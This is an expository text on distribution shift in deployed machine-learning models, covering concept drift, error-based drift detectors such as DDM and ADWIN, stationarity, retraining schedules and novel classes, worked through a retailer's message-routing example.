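Suppose the retailer never changed its policy. Staff have always sent damaged-parcel messages to returns if the item came from the retailer's own warehouse and to delivery if it came from an outside seller, but the texts do not mention the seller. If outside sellers' share of these messages rises from 5% to 60%, so does the probability that such a message belongs in delivery. To someone who sees only texts and labels, this looks like a new policy. A retrained network would send these messages to delivery and still get 40% of them wrong. If the engineers added the seller to the inputs, the network could learn a rule that holds for any mix of sellers.

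Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study the case where the unrecorded variable, U, influences the inputs and the answer. A change in P(U) can then alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) at once, so the corrections for covariate shift and label shift are no longer justified. In one simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, but a linear model trained on X alone learns that Y falls as X rises, because environments with a higher average X have a lower average Y. Three methods designed to handle new environments made much the same mistake. Adding an input that carried information about U improved the predictions. This supports recording more about each case, even if the extra inputs do not cause the answer.

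### Why the inputs cannot reveal a pure concept drift

The retailer's new policy leaves P(X) unchanged, and no monitor that examines only messages or the network's reactions to them can detect it. The proof is short. Let P₀ be the joint distribution before the policy and P₁ the one after it, with P₀(X) = P₁(X). While the weights are fixed, every activation and output is a function g(X) of the input. For any set A of possible values, let g⁻¹(A) be the set of inputs for which g(X) lies in A. Then

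P₁(g(X) ∈ A) = P₁(X ∈ g⁻¹(A)) = P₀(X ∈ g⁻¹(A)) = P₀(g(X) ∈ A).

The middle step holds because the input distribution is the same before and after the policy, so the distribution of every activation and output is also unchanged.

The same reasoning covers any test on a batch of messages. A test computes a statistic T(X₁, …, Xₙ), possibly using random numbers, and raises an alarm if the result is large. If the messages are independent draws, the whole batch has the same distribution under P₀ and P₁, and so does T. The probability of an alarm after the drift therefore equals the false-alarm rate before it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the new policy 5% of the time, however many messages it examines. If the messages depend on each other, the result still holds as long as whole sequences of messages have the same distribution before and after the drift.

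The proof also applies to monitors based on disagreement between models, since they use only old labels and new inputs. Detecting the drift requires an observation that depends on the new correct answers, such as new labels or a count of messages that staff move from one queue to another. The engineers could also learn of the change by reading the new policy.

Published claims of label-free concept drift detection are compatible with this result, because they concern cases where P(X) changes as well. Pham and colleagues note that such detectors assume the two changes happen together. For example, *Towards Reliable AI in 6G* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) reports that two label-free detectors beat standard error-based ones by 20 to 40 percentage points on wireless network data, but it considers only drift in both P(X) and P(Y|X). One of the two detectors treats the deployed model's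 most confident predictions on new data as true labels. Applied to the retailer's network, it would label the damaged-parcel messages "returns" and detect no drift.

### Detecting drift from the error rate

When labels do arrive, the simplest approach is to record each prediction as right or wrong and test whether mistakes have become more frequent. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, does this as follows:

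1. After i labelled examples, compute the share of mistakes so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2·s_min, issue a warning and start saving examples.
4. If pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3·s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the examples saved since the warning. If the error falls back before this point, treat the warning as a false alarm.

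Say the retailer has checked 1,000 messages and found 50 mistakes, and that pᵢ + sᵢ has never been lower. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.0069. The warning threshold is 0.0638 and the drift threshold is 0.0707. The policy now raises the error rate to 12.6%. If mistakes occur at exactly this rate, m further labels give

p = (50 + 0.126m) / (1,000 + m).

With m = 99, p is 0.0568 and s is 0.0070, so their sum just passes the warning threshold. With m = 220, p is 0.0637 and the sum passes the drift threshold. In practice, the alarm would come somewhat earlier or later by chance.

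When DDM raises the alarm, its running error rate is only 6.4%, about half the current rate, because the old labels dilute the new ones. The dilution gets worse the longer the network has worked well. After 10,000 labels with a 5% error rate, DDM would need about 600 new labels to raise the alarm. Bayram and colleagues describe a variant called RDDM that periodically discards old examples to prevent this loss of sensitivity.

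Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, with 1,000 examples before each change. In one, a neural network learned which points lie below a sine curve, and then the two classes swapped. The network's final error was 48.9% without drift detection and 1.9% with it. On a dataset where a circular boundary moved in stages, detection reduced the error only from 23.3% to 22.5%. They expected no drift in census data from a single point in time, and DDM detected none.

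DDM's remedy is to train a new model on the examples that arrive between the warning and the alarm. This would not suit the retailer, because only 121 labels arrive in that period, about ten of them for damaged parcels, and that is too few to train a text classifier from scratch.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids the dilution by comparing recent results with older ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user need not guess how fast the data change, and proved bounds on its rates of false positives and false negatives. It keeps a window W of recent results, with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. As new results arrive, it considers different ways to split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the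 older part. In the form that Gama and colleagues give, the threshold is

ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ), with m = 2 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

Here |W| is the number of results in the window, and δ controls how readily the method raises an alarm. The threshold shrinks as both parts of the window grow, so a small difference raises an alarm only when both parts contain many results. The method stores a compressed summary of the window, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

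The policy raises the error rate by 7.6 points. ADWIN would need about 835 new labels to detect this if it had 1,000 older ones and used δ = 0.2, the default that Gama and colleagues mention. With 10,000 older labels, it would need only about 560. A long stable history thus helps ADWIN but hinders DDM. These numbers are sensitive to the constants. Bayram and colleagues print a version that requires a difference of 2ε, and with 1,000 older labels, no number of new ones would then be enough. Many implementations react sooner because they use a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the results. An ADWIN alarm indicates only that the error rate has changed, not that retraining would be worthwhile.

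An error-based alarm also does not identify the kind of change. The surge in short messages raised the network's error rate to 12.5%, and the new policy raises it to 12.6%, so DDM and ADWIN would react almost identically to the two. Distinguishing them requires comparing error rates on similar messages over time. The error rate on short messages was 25% both before and after the surge, whereas the rate on damaged-parcel messages jumps from 5% to nearly 100% under the new policy. Ten labelled damaged-parcel messages would therefore be stronger evidence of the policy change than a hundred random ones.

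### The cost and delay of labels

DDM and ADWIN need a steady supply of labels, which experts have to provide in many applications. Pham and colleagues found that existing methods designed to save labels still needed them for 5% of the data on average, and sometimes for all of it. Their method, CDSeer, trains a second "inspector" model alongside the deployed one. It clusters recent inputs, and experts label a few from each cluster (at most about 1% of the data). CDSeer then spreads those labels to similar inputs and trains the inspector on them. A standard detector such as DDM checks whether the inspector and the deployed model have begun to disagree more often.

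On Ericsson's own data, CDSeer improved precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by 57.1% over the earlier method and used 99% fewer labels. For the retailer, 1% of a week's traffic is 100 messages, and a random sample of that size would include about eight concerning damaged parcels. Clustering could help ensure that these messages are represented, provided they form their own cluster.

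Label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of its correct answer, can matter more than the choice of detector. If the retailer immediately learned the correct queue for all 10,000 weekly messages, the 220 labels DDM needs would arrive in under four hours, during which the policy would cause about 17 extra mistakes. If staff instead checked 400 random messages a week and each result took three weeks to come back, the 220 labels would take about four days to collect. The alarm would then come 25 days after the policy began, when the network had made about 2,700 extra mistakes. A detector that needed half as many labels would raise the alarm only two days sooner, but returning the results within a week would raise it two weeks sooner.

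Delay can also bias the error rate. If customers complain within days about misrouted messages but nobody confirms correctly routed ones, the earliest labels are mostly for misrouted messages, and DDM may raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A detector should therefore use labels from a sample that the engineers chose in advance, and wait until nearly all the labels for a given week have arrived.

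### Evidence from real data

Documenting a change in P(Y|X) in a working system is hard because it requires labels for similar inputs from before and after the change. One much-used case comes from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia. Gama, Medas and colleagues analysed 45,312 half-hourly records from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. The inputs were the day of the week, the time, electricity demand in New South Wales and in Victoria, and the scheduled transfer between states. The task was to predict how the price would move relative to its average over the previous 24 hours. During this period the market expanded to include neighbouring areas, a change that none of the inputs directly recorded. The areas could then buy one another's surplus power, and price extremes became milder.

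They trained decision trees on different stretches of the past and tested them on the last day and the last week of the data. The table shows the error rates.

| Training data | Last day | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier records | 18.7% | 23.5% |
| The previous year | 12.5% | 24.7% |
| Recent records chosen by DDM | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| The best starting date, found in hindsight | 10.4% | 19.0% |

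For the one-week test, DDM selected only the records since 16 September 1998, about two and a half months. The tree trained on these records made about 67 mistakes on the week's 336 records, compared with 79 for the tree trained on all the data, which covered more than two years. We would expect this improvement if the relation between demand and price had changed, but prices also vary with the season, so recent months might simply resemble the test week more closely. On the last day, the error rate fell from 18.7% to 10.4%, but that day has only 48 records, so the difference is five mistakes instead of nine. Gama, Medas and colleagues write that they do not know when drift occurs in these data, or whether it occurs at all.

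In other fields the cause of a changed P(Y|X) is clearer. Reddy and colleagues discuss predicting which households in the United States receive food stamps. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so the correct answer for identical households can differ between states. In medicine, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) notes that new coding standards can change both the recorded inputs and the definition of the outcome, causing covariate shift and concept drift together. In education, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025) describes earlier work on detecting when students are gaming a learning program, in which newer models had more trouble with later data than classic decision trees did.

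The best evidence on how common such changes are comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. They point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that findings about which algorithms work best may not hold when P(Y|X) changes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the result as plausible because tables often lack variables that affect the answer.

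Five datasets are too few to say how often a deployed network will face concept drift. If missing variables explain the drift, it should be less common when the inputs contain most of what determines the correct answer. A photograph of a cat usually contains everything needed to label it, while a row of census data rarely contains everything that determines a person's income. The retailer's messages fall in between, because the text usually shows what the customer wants but not the routing policy.

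## Statistical nonstationarity and how it differs from drift

Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift are differences between two distributions, one from training and one from later use. Stationarity is instead a property of a whole random process, such as the retailer's weekly count of returns messages over many years.

Let Z(t) be the value of the process at time t. The process is *strictly stationary* if moving all the times by the same amount never changes the joint probabilities. For any times t₁, …, tₙ and any shift τ, the values

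Z(t₁), …, Z(tₙ) and Z(t₁ + τ), …, Z(tₙ + τ)

must have the same joint distribution. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, give the definition in this form. It covers more than single times. For example, the chance that two consecutive weeks are both busy must be the same all year round.

*Weak stationarity* requires only a constant mean, a finite variance, and a covariance between Z(t) and Z(t + h) that depends only on the gap h. A strictly stationary process with finite variance is also weakly stationary. A weakly stationary process may not be strictly stationary, because its distribution can change shape over time while keeping the same mean and variance.

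The four processes below are nonstationary in both senses. In each, e(t) is independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ².

| Process | Formula | What depends on t |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Z(t) = a + bt + e(t) | the mean |
| Seasonal cycle | Z(t) = a + b·sin(2πt/52) + e(t) | the mean, which repeats every 52 weeks |
| Random walk | Z(t) = Z(t − 1) + e(t), starting at 0 | the variance, which is tσ² |
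| Changing variance | Z(t) = g(t)·e(t) | the variance, which is g(t)²σ² |

### The claim that nonstationarity and drift are equivalent

Read and Žliobaitė call a series nonstationary if the joint distribution of a window of consecutive values can depend on where the window starts. When the window holds one value, this condition becomes their formula for concept drift, a change in P(X,Y) between two times. They conclude that nonstationarity in time series is equivalent to concept drift in data streams.

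A process is nonstationary if its distribution at single times changes, but it can also be nonstationary when only the distribution of longer windows changes. In discrete time, Hinder, Artelt and Hammer cover both cases by treating each window as one observation, so that a process is strictly stationary exactly when windows of every length have no drift. Read and Žliobaitė's definition of drift also requires the change to be unforeseeable, so a predictable trend is nonstationary but not drift under their definition.

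In their paper on dependent data, Hinder and colleagues accept that drift and nonstationarity are equivalent when data points are independent. They prove that the equivalence also holds for many independent copies of a dependent process if one value is taken at a random time from each copy, such as one message from each of a thousand similar retailers. But a deployed network usually receives one retailer's history, which is a single dependent series, and they reject the equivalence for that case with two counterexamples.

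### Two stationary processes that defeat a fixed model

The first process runs from time 0 to time 1 and takes only the values −1 and 1. It starts at −1 with probability p and at 1 otherwise, and it switches sign exactly once, at a uniformly random time. By time t, the switch has happened with probability t, so

P(Z(t) = −1) = (1 − t)·p + t·(1 − p).

If p = 1/2, this is 1/2 at every time. The joint distribution of Z(s) and Z(t) also depends only on the gap between s and t, since the two values differ only if the switch falls between those times, which has probability |t − s|. Yet every history contains a jump, and a model that had learned the value before the jump would be wrong after it.

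The second process produces labelled examples. Each input x is a random point in the cube [−1, 1]^d, and its label is 1 if w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise. A new random weight vector w replaces the old one every N steps. Since w is as likely as −w, any given input has a probability of 1/2 of having label 1 at every step, and P(X,Y) never changes. However, a network could learn the current rule almost perfectly within a block of N steps, and after the next change of w it would be right only half the time on average.

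Suppose a manager tosses a coin on the first of each month to decide whether the returns team or the delivery team handles support messages about damaged parcels. Anyone who doesn't know the results would give each team a probability of 1/2 on any date. A network trained in a month when the returns team handles these messages sorts them well until a toss assigns them to the delivery team, and then gets nearly all of them wrong.

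In these examples, Hinder and colleagues define stationarity by the distribution at each single time. Strict stationarity is harder to satisfy because the joint distribution across several times must also stay the same when all of them are shifted equally. The first process with p = 1/2 still qualifies within its interval, but the second needs a modification. With one-dimensional inputs, two consecutive positive inputs always have the same label within a block, but only half the time across a redraw. If the redraws come at known times N, 2N, 3N and so on, the joint probabilities depend on the time, and the process is not strictly stationary. If the time of the first redraw is random, with N equally likely positions, any consecutive pair has a 1/N chance of straddling a redraw, so two positive inputs have the same label with probability 1 − 1/(2N) at every time. This version is strictly stationary,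 and the rule still changes just as often, so the objection still holds under the stricter definition.

The disagreement is about what to treat as random. Averaged over all possible coin tosses, nothing changes from month to month, but given the tosses that actually happened, P(Y|X) changes at the start of some months. The retailer's network has to work under one sequence of tosses, so concept drift here means a change in P(Y|X) given the circumstances that occurred.

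Hinder and colleagues tested standard methods on such data. A kernel change-point detector, which looks for the point where a series changes, located the jump in the first process to within two samples, whether or not the value of p made the process stationary. When they gave it one value from each of many histories, it raised an alarm only for the nonstationary version. They also ran two common tests of stationarity, the augmented Dickey–Fuller and KPSS tests, on single histories, and the p-values did not differ between the stationary and nonstationary versions. An engineer who runs such a test on one recorded series therefore learns about features of that series, and a "stationary" result does not guarantee that a fixed network will keep working.

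### Consistency as an alternative

A definition of "no drift" for a single history can't simply require that the values never change, because only constant series would qualify. Hinder and colleagues propose a property called *consistency*, which compares one model for the whole period with separate models for parts of it. Given a set of permitted models f, a history is consistent if

min over all splits into windows W₁, …, Wₖ of Σᵢ min_f loss(f, Wᵢ) = min_f loss(f, whole period).

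The left side can never exceed the right, because one can use the same model in every window. If the left side is smaller, some split of the history allows a better fit than a single model does, and the history is inconsistent.

Consistency depends on which models are permitted. A steady upward trend is inconsistent if only constants are permitted, but consistent if all straight lines are. The coin-toss policy is inconsistent for models whose only input is the message text, but it would be consistent for models that also receive the result of the latest toss. This matches the informal idea behind the proposal, that drift is a change a model cannot handle without retraining.

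With noisy data, separate models nearly always fit slightly better by chance, so a practical test must allow for noise. Hinder and colleagues fit one model to the whole series and average its errors over k neighbouring time points. Independent noise mostly cancels in these averages, while a systematic misfit remains. On simulated waves whose timing shifted halfway through, their test detected the shift and five existing methods did not. However, all the data were artificial, and the fitted models consisted of smooth trends and cycles, which suit such waves well. They write that it is still unclear how much the discrepancy between stationarity and drift matters.

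### Nonstationary data with an unchanged rule

Conversely, a process can be nonstationary while the rule for predicting it stays the same. If the input is today's value of the random walk and the correct answer is tomorrow's, the best forecast is always today's value, with an error variance of σ². P(Y|X) is fixed, so old examples remain correct, but P(X) spreads out, with a standard deviation of 10σ on day 100 and 100σ on day 10,000. This is covariate shift. A network trained on the first 100 days could still fail later, because most later inputs would lie outside the range it had seen.

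The same would be true of the retailer if short messages had taken a year to rise steadily from 4% to 40% of traffic. The inputs would have a trend of three percentage points a month, but each text would still belong in the same queue.

A change in variance can make a forecast's stated uncertainty wrong without changing the best single forecast. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation doubles. A 95% interval set before the change then contains the outcome only about 67% of the time. This is concept drift because P(Y|X) has changed, even though the best single forecast is the same.

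Hinder and colleagues use the wave sin(t + U), where U is a random starting phase, to show that stationarity has little to do with predictability. The process is stationary if U is uniform over a full cycle, but not if U is uniform over any shorter range. In either case, two observations at random times are enough to work out U and predict every later value exactly.

### Recent data are few and older data are stale

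When a process keeps changing, an engineer has to decide how many past examples to use. Suppose some quantity, such as the average of a feature, moves by v with each new example, and individual examples have a standard deviation of s. The engineer estimates its current value by averaging the last n examples. Their average age is about n/2, so the estimate is behind by vn/2. It also has a sampling error of s/√n. The total is

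E(n) = vn/2 + s/√n.

Setting the derivative to zero gives v/2 = s/(2n^(3/2)), and so the best window is

n = (s/v)^(2/3).

For s = 1 and v = 0.00001, that is about 2,150 examples.

| Examples in the window | Staleness error | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0025 | 0.0447 | 0.0472 |
| 2,154 | 0.0108 | 0.0215 | 0.0323 |
| 10,000 | 0.0500 | 0.0100 | 0.0600 |

The exact window length is not critical. Halving the best length raises the total error by only 11%, and doubling it raises the error by only 14%. Minimising the sum of the squared errors instead would make the best window 26% longer. If the process changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

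At 10,000 messages a week, v = 0.00001 means a change of a tenth of a standard deviation each week, and the best window covers about a day and a half. If measuring the quantity requires labels and staff label only 400 messages a week, the same weekly change is 0.00025 per labelled message. The best window then shrinks to about 250 labels, which take a little over four days to collect, so the estimate is noisier and relies on older data. The total error roughly triples to 0.094.

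This calculation is for estimating a single number. A neural network has many more parameters to estimate, so it needs a longer window or must start from its existing weights. The formula also assumes independent examples. For a single dependent series, Hinder and colleagues describe an "uncertainty principle" in which a short window contains limited information however densely one samples it, and a longer window mixes different distributions. For example, reading a thermometer every second instead of every minute hardly helps establish the normal temperature for July.

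The formula also assumes steady change. After a sudden policy change, the best window for the affected messages starts on the day of the change. In a seasonal process, the most relevant examples may be a year old. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) refits its models every day on the previous 364 days, because earlier comparisons had found about one year to be the best single window for electricity prices. This window contains every season once and every weekday 52 times.

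### Keeping a network accurate through the seasons

Suppose the retailer's label shift, in which returns rise to 40% of messages and billing falls to 30%, recurs every January and ends by March. Most messages clearly belong in one queue, but some are ambiguous. In an ordinary week there might be 200 ambiguous messages, of which 100 belong in billing, 80 in returns and 20 in delivery. In a January week there might be 240, of which 60 belong in billing, 160 in returns and 20 in delivery. A network does best by sending all the ambiguous messages to the most likely queue, which is billing in an ordinary week and returns in January.

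| Network | Correct in a January week (of 240) | Correct in a March week (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary months | 60 | 100 |
| Retrained on January's messages | 160 | 80 |
| Trained on full years, with the month as an input | 160 | 100 |

The retrained network makes 100 more correct decisions a week in January but 20 fewer a week from March onwards. Even if the new weights were in place for all of January, the gains over four weeks would total 400, while the losses over the 44 weeks from March to December would total 880. Retraining again in March would restore the lost accuracy until the next January, whereas the third network does not need retraining in either month.

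Hinder and colleagues explain in their survey of drift monitoring that P(Y|X) changes over time exactly when the label still depends on time even when the input is known. Adding the month to X removes that dependence if the time of year matters only through the month, which is why the extra input works. The classes still follow a yearly cycle, so the process is as nonstationary as before, but the network can now represent it with fixed weights.

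The training data must cover the cycle. If all of it comes from January, the month never varies, so the network can't learn anything from the month. If it includes only one January, the network can't tell a yearly peak from a one-off surge. The time input should also be one that repeats, such as the month or the position in the yearly cycle, because a running count of weeks since launch would take a new value in every week of use. If next January's peak were much larger than usual, the label-shift correction could adjust the outputs further, because only the class frequencies would have changed.

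*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the bank ING uses to forecast the processor and memory needs of its servers two weeks ahead. The system's calendar inputs include the month, the quarter, and whether a reading comes from a weekend or the start or end of a month. The study's records run only from February to November 2023, which is too short to show whether a pattern repeats every year.

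Another option for numeric series is *differencing*, which means modeling the change Z(t) − Z(t − 1) instead of Z(t). The trend in the first table becomes b + e(t) − e(t − 1), which has a constant mean, and the random walk becomes e(t). Subtracting the value from 52 weeks earlier removes an exact yearly cycle. The retailer could use differencing to forecast how many returns messages will arrive, but not to sort their texts. Differencing can add noise, since e(t) − e(t − 1) has twice the variance of e(t). It also does not remove a changing variance or correct for a change in how the inputs determine the answer.

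The engineers could also update an estimate after every observation by moving it a small fraction α towards the new value. This has the same sampling error and lag as averaging over a window of about 2/α examples, so choosing α involves the same trade-off as choosing a window length. An estimate that closely follows the last few weeks also contains almost no information about the previous January by the time the next one arrives. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues ruled out updating on every reading because the system would have to recompute its inputs each time and the records had many gaps. A data scientist also had to check each new model before it was used.

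### How often forecasting models need retraining

Forecasting is convenient for studying retraining because the correct answer becomes known without manual labeling once the forecast date has passed. Forecasting networks also take recent values of the series as inputs, so they can follow a rising or falling level with fixed weights as long as the relation between recent and future values stays the same.

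Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models, five of them neural networks, each trained across thousands of sales series at once. The data were 28,298 daily series from Walmart shops and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Over a test year, retraining schedules ranged from weekly to never. Without retraining, the accuracy of most models' point forecasts fell by less than 5%. Forecasts of the range of likely sales were more sensitive, with losses of up to 5 or 6%. Averaged over the models, the best retraining interval for point forecasts was three to four weeks on the Walmart data and eight to ten weeks on the online data. For range forecasts, it was about two weeks on the Walmart data and four on the online data. Zanotti attributes the small losses to stable demand in both datasets and warns that the results may not apply to data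 with strong trends or drift.

In a companion study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti added daily series from the M4 forecasting competition and measured how much the forecast for a given date changed between one forecasting round and the next. Less retraining made point forecasts more stable, and some neural networks became slightly more accurate on the M4 data. Classical models fitted to one series at a time instead lost accuracy steadily as the gaps between updates grew. Zanotti attributes the difference to what the global models learn from other series.

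Even for single-series models, some updates are unnecessary. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, separates re-estimating a model's parameters from choosing a new type of model. In tests of exponential smoothing, a simple non-neural method, on 47,982 monthly series, choosing the type on a fixed schedule that used less computation was as accurate as choosing it at every review. Using forecast errors to decide when to search for a new type did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches. A more elaborate trigger beat its matching schedule by 0.4% at an 18-month horizon.

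The results are much less uniform in Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*. They tested three forecasters, DLinear (a simple linear network), iTransformer and TimesNet, on eight standard datasets. Each retraining started from the current weights and used the latest 1,000 time steps. The table shows how retraining on a regular schedule changed the mean squared error on four of the datasets, compared with never retraining. Negative numbers are improvements.

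| Data | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer, every 15 minutes (ETTm1) | −1% | −17% | −26% |
| Road traffic, hourly | −2% | +0.3% | −23% |
| Exchange rates, daily | −12% | +7% | −8% |
| Electricity transformer, hourly (ETTh2) | −7% | −1% | +6% |

The same data thus led to opposite conclusions about retraining for different networks, so the amount of nonstationarity in a series cannot by itself determine a retraining schedule. Retraining may also have helped partly by improving a poor initial fit. On the 15-minute transformer data, regular retraining reduced TimesNet's error from 0.538 to 0.398, but DLinear's error was 0.365 without any retraining, so choosing DLinear at the start would have helped more. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Germany's market for reserve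 power. Weekly or monthly retraining changed revenue only marginally, sometimes for the worse, and the paper suggests that testing more types of model may be a better use of computing time. However, the test period was only a seventh of the data, so retraining could add few new examples.

Kwak and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from recent errors when the forecasts were about to get worse, and retrained only then. This policy had the best average rank for all three forecasters, though on exchange rates it raised iTransformer's error by 20%. To isolate the effect of timing, they spread the same number of updates evenly over the test period for DLinear. Even spacing did worse on seven of the eight datasets, and on four of them it was worse than never retraining. But on one hourly dataset, about 17 evenly spaced updates gave an error of 0.56, while the study's ordinary fixed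 schedule gave 0.45 with 16 updates, so something other than timing may explain part of the difference between even spacing and the network's schedule.

At ING, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared monthly retraining with retraining after a drift alarm, using tree-based models on 16 series from eight machines. Retraining only after alarms reduced the number of retrainings by 50 to 67%, and the error changed by less than 7% in either direction on 15 of the 16 series. The error rose by 19% on the remaining series, which recorded one machine's memory use. The detector monitors statistical features of the series, such as variance and autocorrelation, and does not use the forecast errors. After each alarm, it is inactive until it has collected a new reference window. That machine's load changed in short, sudden bursts, and the detector probably missed some of them while it was inactive.

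## Novelty, or classes missing from training

When the retailer launches its subscription product, some messages belong to a class that the network has no output for, whereas after covariate shift, label shift or concept drift, the correct class for every message is still one of the network's outputs.

Webb and colleagues define a novel class as a class y with P(Y = y) = 0 at one time and P(Y = y) > 0 at a later time. In their example, a model predicts which option a visitor will select on a web page, and the owner then adds another option to the page. Researchers who study data streams call this concept evolution. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a class as novel until the model has trained on it and added it to the label set. A class can be novel under this definition but not under Webb's. For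 example, a class that makes up one message in 10,000 already has a positive probability, but a random sample of 10,000 training messages has a 37% chance of containing none of it.

Suppose subscription messages grow to 5% of traffic, or 500 of the 10,000 messages a week, while the other three kinds shrink in proportion. The network still sorts 95% of the other 9,500 messages correctly, or 9,025, but it gets all 500 subscription messages wrong. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 90.3%. Retraining on any number of examples from the three old queues could at best remove the 475 mistakes on old kinds of message, so accuracy could never exceed 95%.

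### Cases that resemble a new class

A single strange message is an outlier, which Webb and colleagues leave to the separate field of anomaly detection. A corrupted input, such as a message that a software fault cut off after ten characters, still belongs in one of the old queues, and the remedy is to repair the fault. Hundreds of similar corrupted inputs can arrive, so a large number of similar strange messages does not prove that a new class exists.

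A rare known class already has an output. The network may seldom choose it because training included few examples, but adding more would fix that without changing the label set. Oliveira and colleagues use the term "recurring class" for one that reappears after a learner has wholly or partly forgotten it to save memory. A network with fixed weights can still recognise a class that disappears and later returns. If the engineers had retrained the network only on messages from the months without that class, it might no longer recognise it.

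### Why the network must choose a known class

The last layer of the network computes a score z for each queue, and the softmax function turns these scores into the three outputs:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The three outputs are all positive and sum to 1, so the largest is always at least 1/3, and no combination of them means "none of these".

The outputs also depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a subscriber asks why the company charged for June, and the scores are 6 for billing, 2 for delivery and 1 for returns. The output for billing is then 0.976. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 would give the same output, although each is five lower. A message that matches all three queues poorly can therefore get the same output for billing as a clear billing message.

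Training does little to prevent this, because the training data contain no subscription messages. Confidence can even grow as inputs become stranger. The scores are weighted sums of the network's features, which are the outputs of its second-to-last layer. If the last layer adds no constants, doubling an input's features doubles the differences between its scores, which raises the billing output from 0.976 to 0.9996. Calibration does not help, because it describes how often the network is right on messages from the old distribution.

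The engineers could replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each queue, so that all three could be low at once. But they would not have trained these outputs on subscription messages either, and a question about a charge would probably still get a high output for billing.

### Whether a new class changes P(X) or P(Y|X)

Writers disagree about what kind of distribution change novel classes represent. Bayram and colleagues and *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) classify them as changes in P(Y). *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) treats them as a change in the inputs that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Webb and colleagues describe a new form of fraud as a change in P(Y|X) for the affected transactions. Fraud was already a class in their example, but the same reasoning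 would apply if the new form had its own class. Because P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does, classifying novelty as a change in P(Y) leaves open whether P(X), P(Y|X) or both changed.

The answer depends on where the new class falls. Let g be the new class and π its share of traffic, and assume that the old classes are otherwise unchanged. Then

P_use(x) = (1 − π) · P_train(x) + π · P(x|g),

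P_use(g|x) = π · P(x|g) / P_use(x).

If an input x from the new class g never occurred before, P_train(x) is zero and P_use(g|x) is 1. There was no earlier P(Y|x), so only the inputs have changed. If x did occur before and g also produces it, the probability of g given x rises from zero to a positive value, so P(Y|X) has changed.

Both can happen at once. Suppose 400 of the weekly subscription messages mention the new product, which no earlier message did, and the other 100 ask for a refund of the last charge, in the same words as 100 of the billing messages.

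| Kind of text | Messages a week | P(subscription \| text) before | P(subscription \| text) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-subscribers write it | 9,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Only subscribers write it | 400 | undefined | 1 |
| Both write it | 200 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second row fits the description by Lesort and colleagues, and the third row contradicts it. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that matches this division. A change is "virtual drift" if the inputs seen so far keep their classification, even when the change brings new labels. Otherwise, it is "real drift".

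Old labelled examples remain useful in both rows. Under the assumption above, the new joint distribution is a mixture,

P_use(x,y) = (1 − π) · P_train(x,y) + π · P_new(x,y),

where P_new covers only the new class. A training set with 95% old examples and 5% subscription examples therefore represents the new traffic correctly, including the ambiguous refund requests. This was not true of the damaged-parcel policy, which made 800 old labels wrong.

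Old labels do become wrong if the new class takes over part of an old one. For instance, the retailer might create a separate queue for messages about refund delays, which used to belong in returns. Customers would write as before, but engineers would have to relabel those old messages.

### A new malware family

Whether new Android malware counts as a novel class depends on which classes the network was trained to predict. Security researchers group malicious apps into families that behave alike, and new families keep appearing. A new family is a novel class for a classifier that predicts an app's family, but not for a detector that only separates malicious from benign apps, because "malicious" was always one of the detector's outputs.

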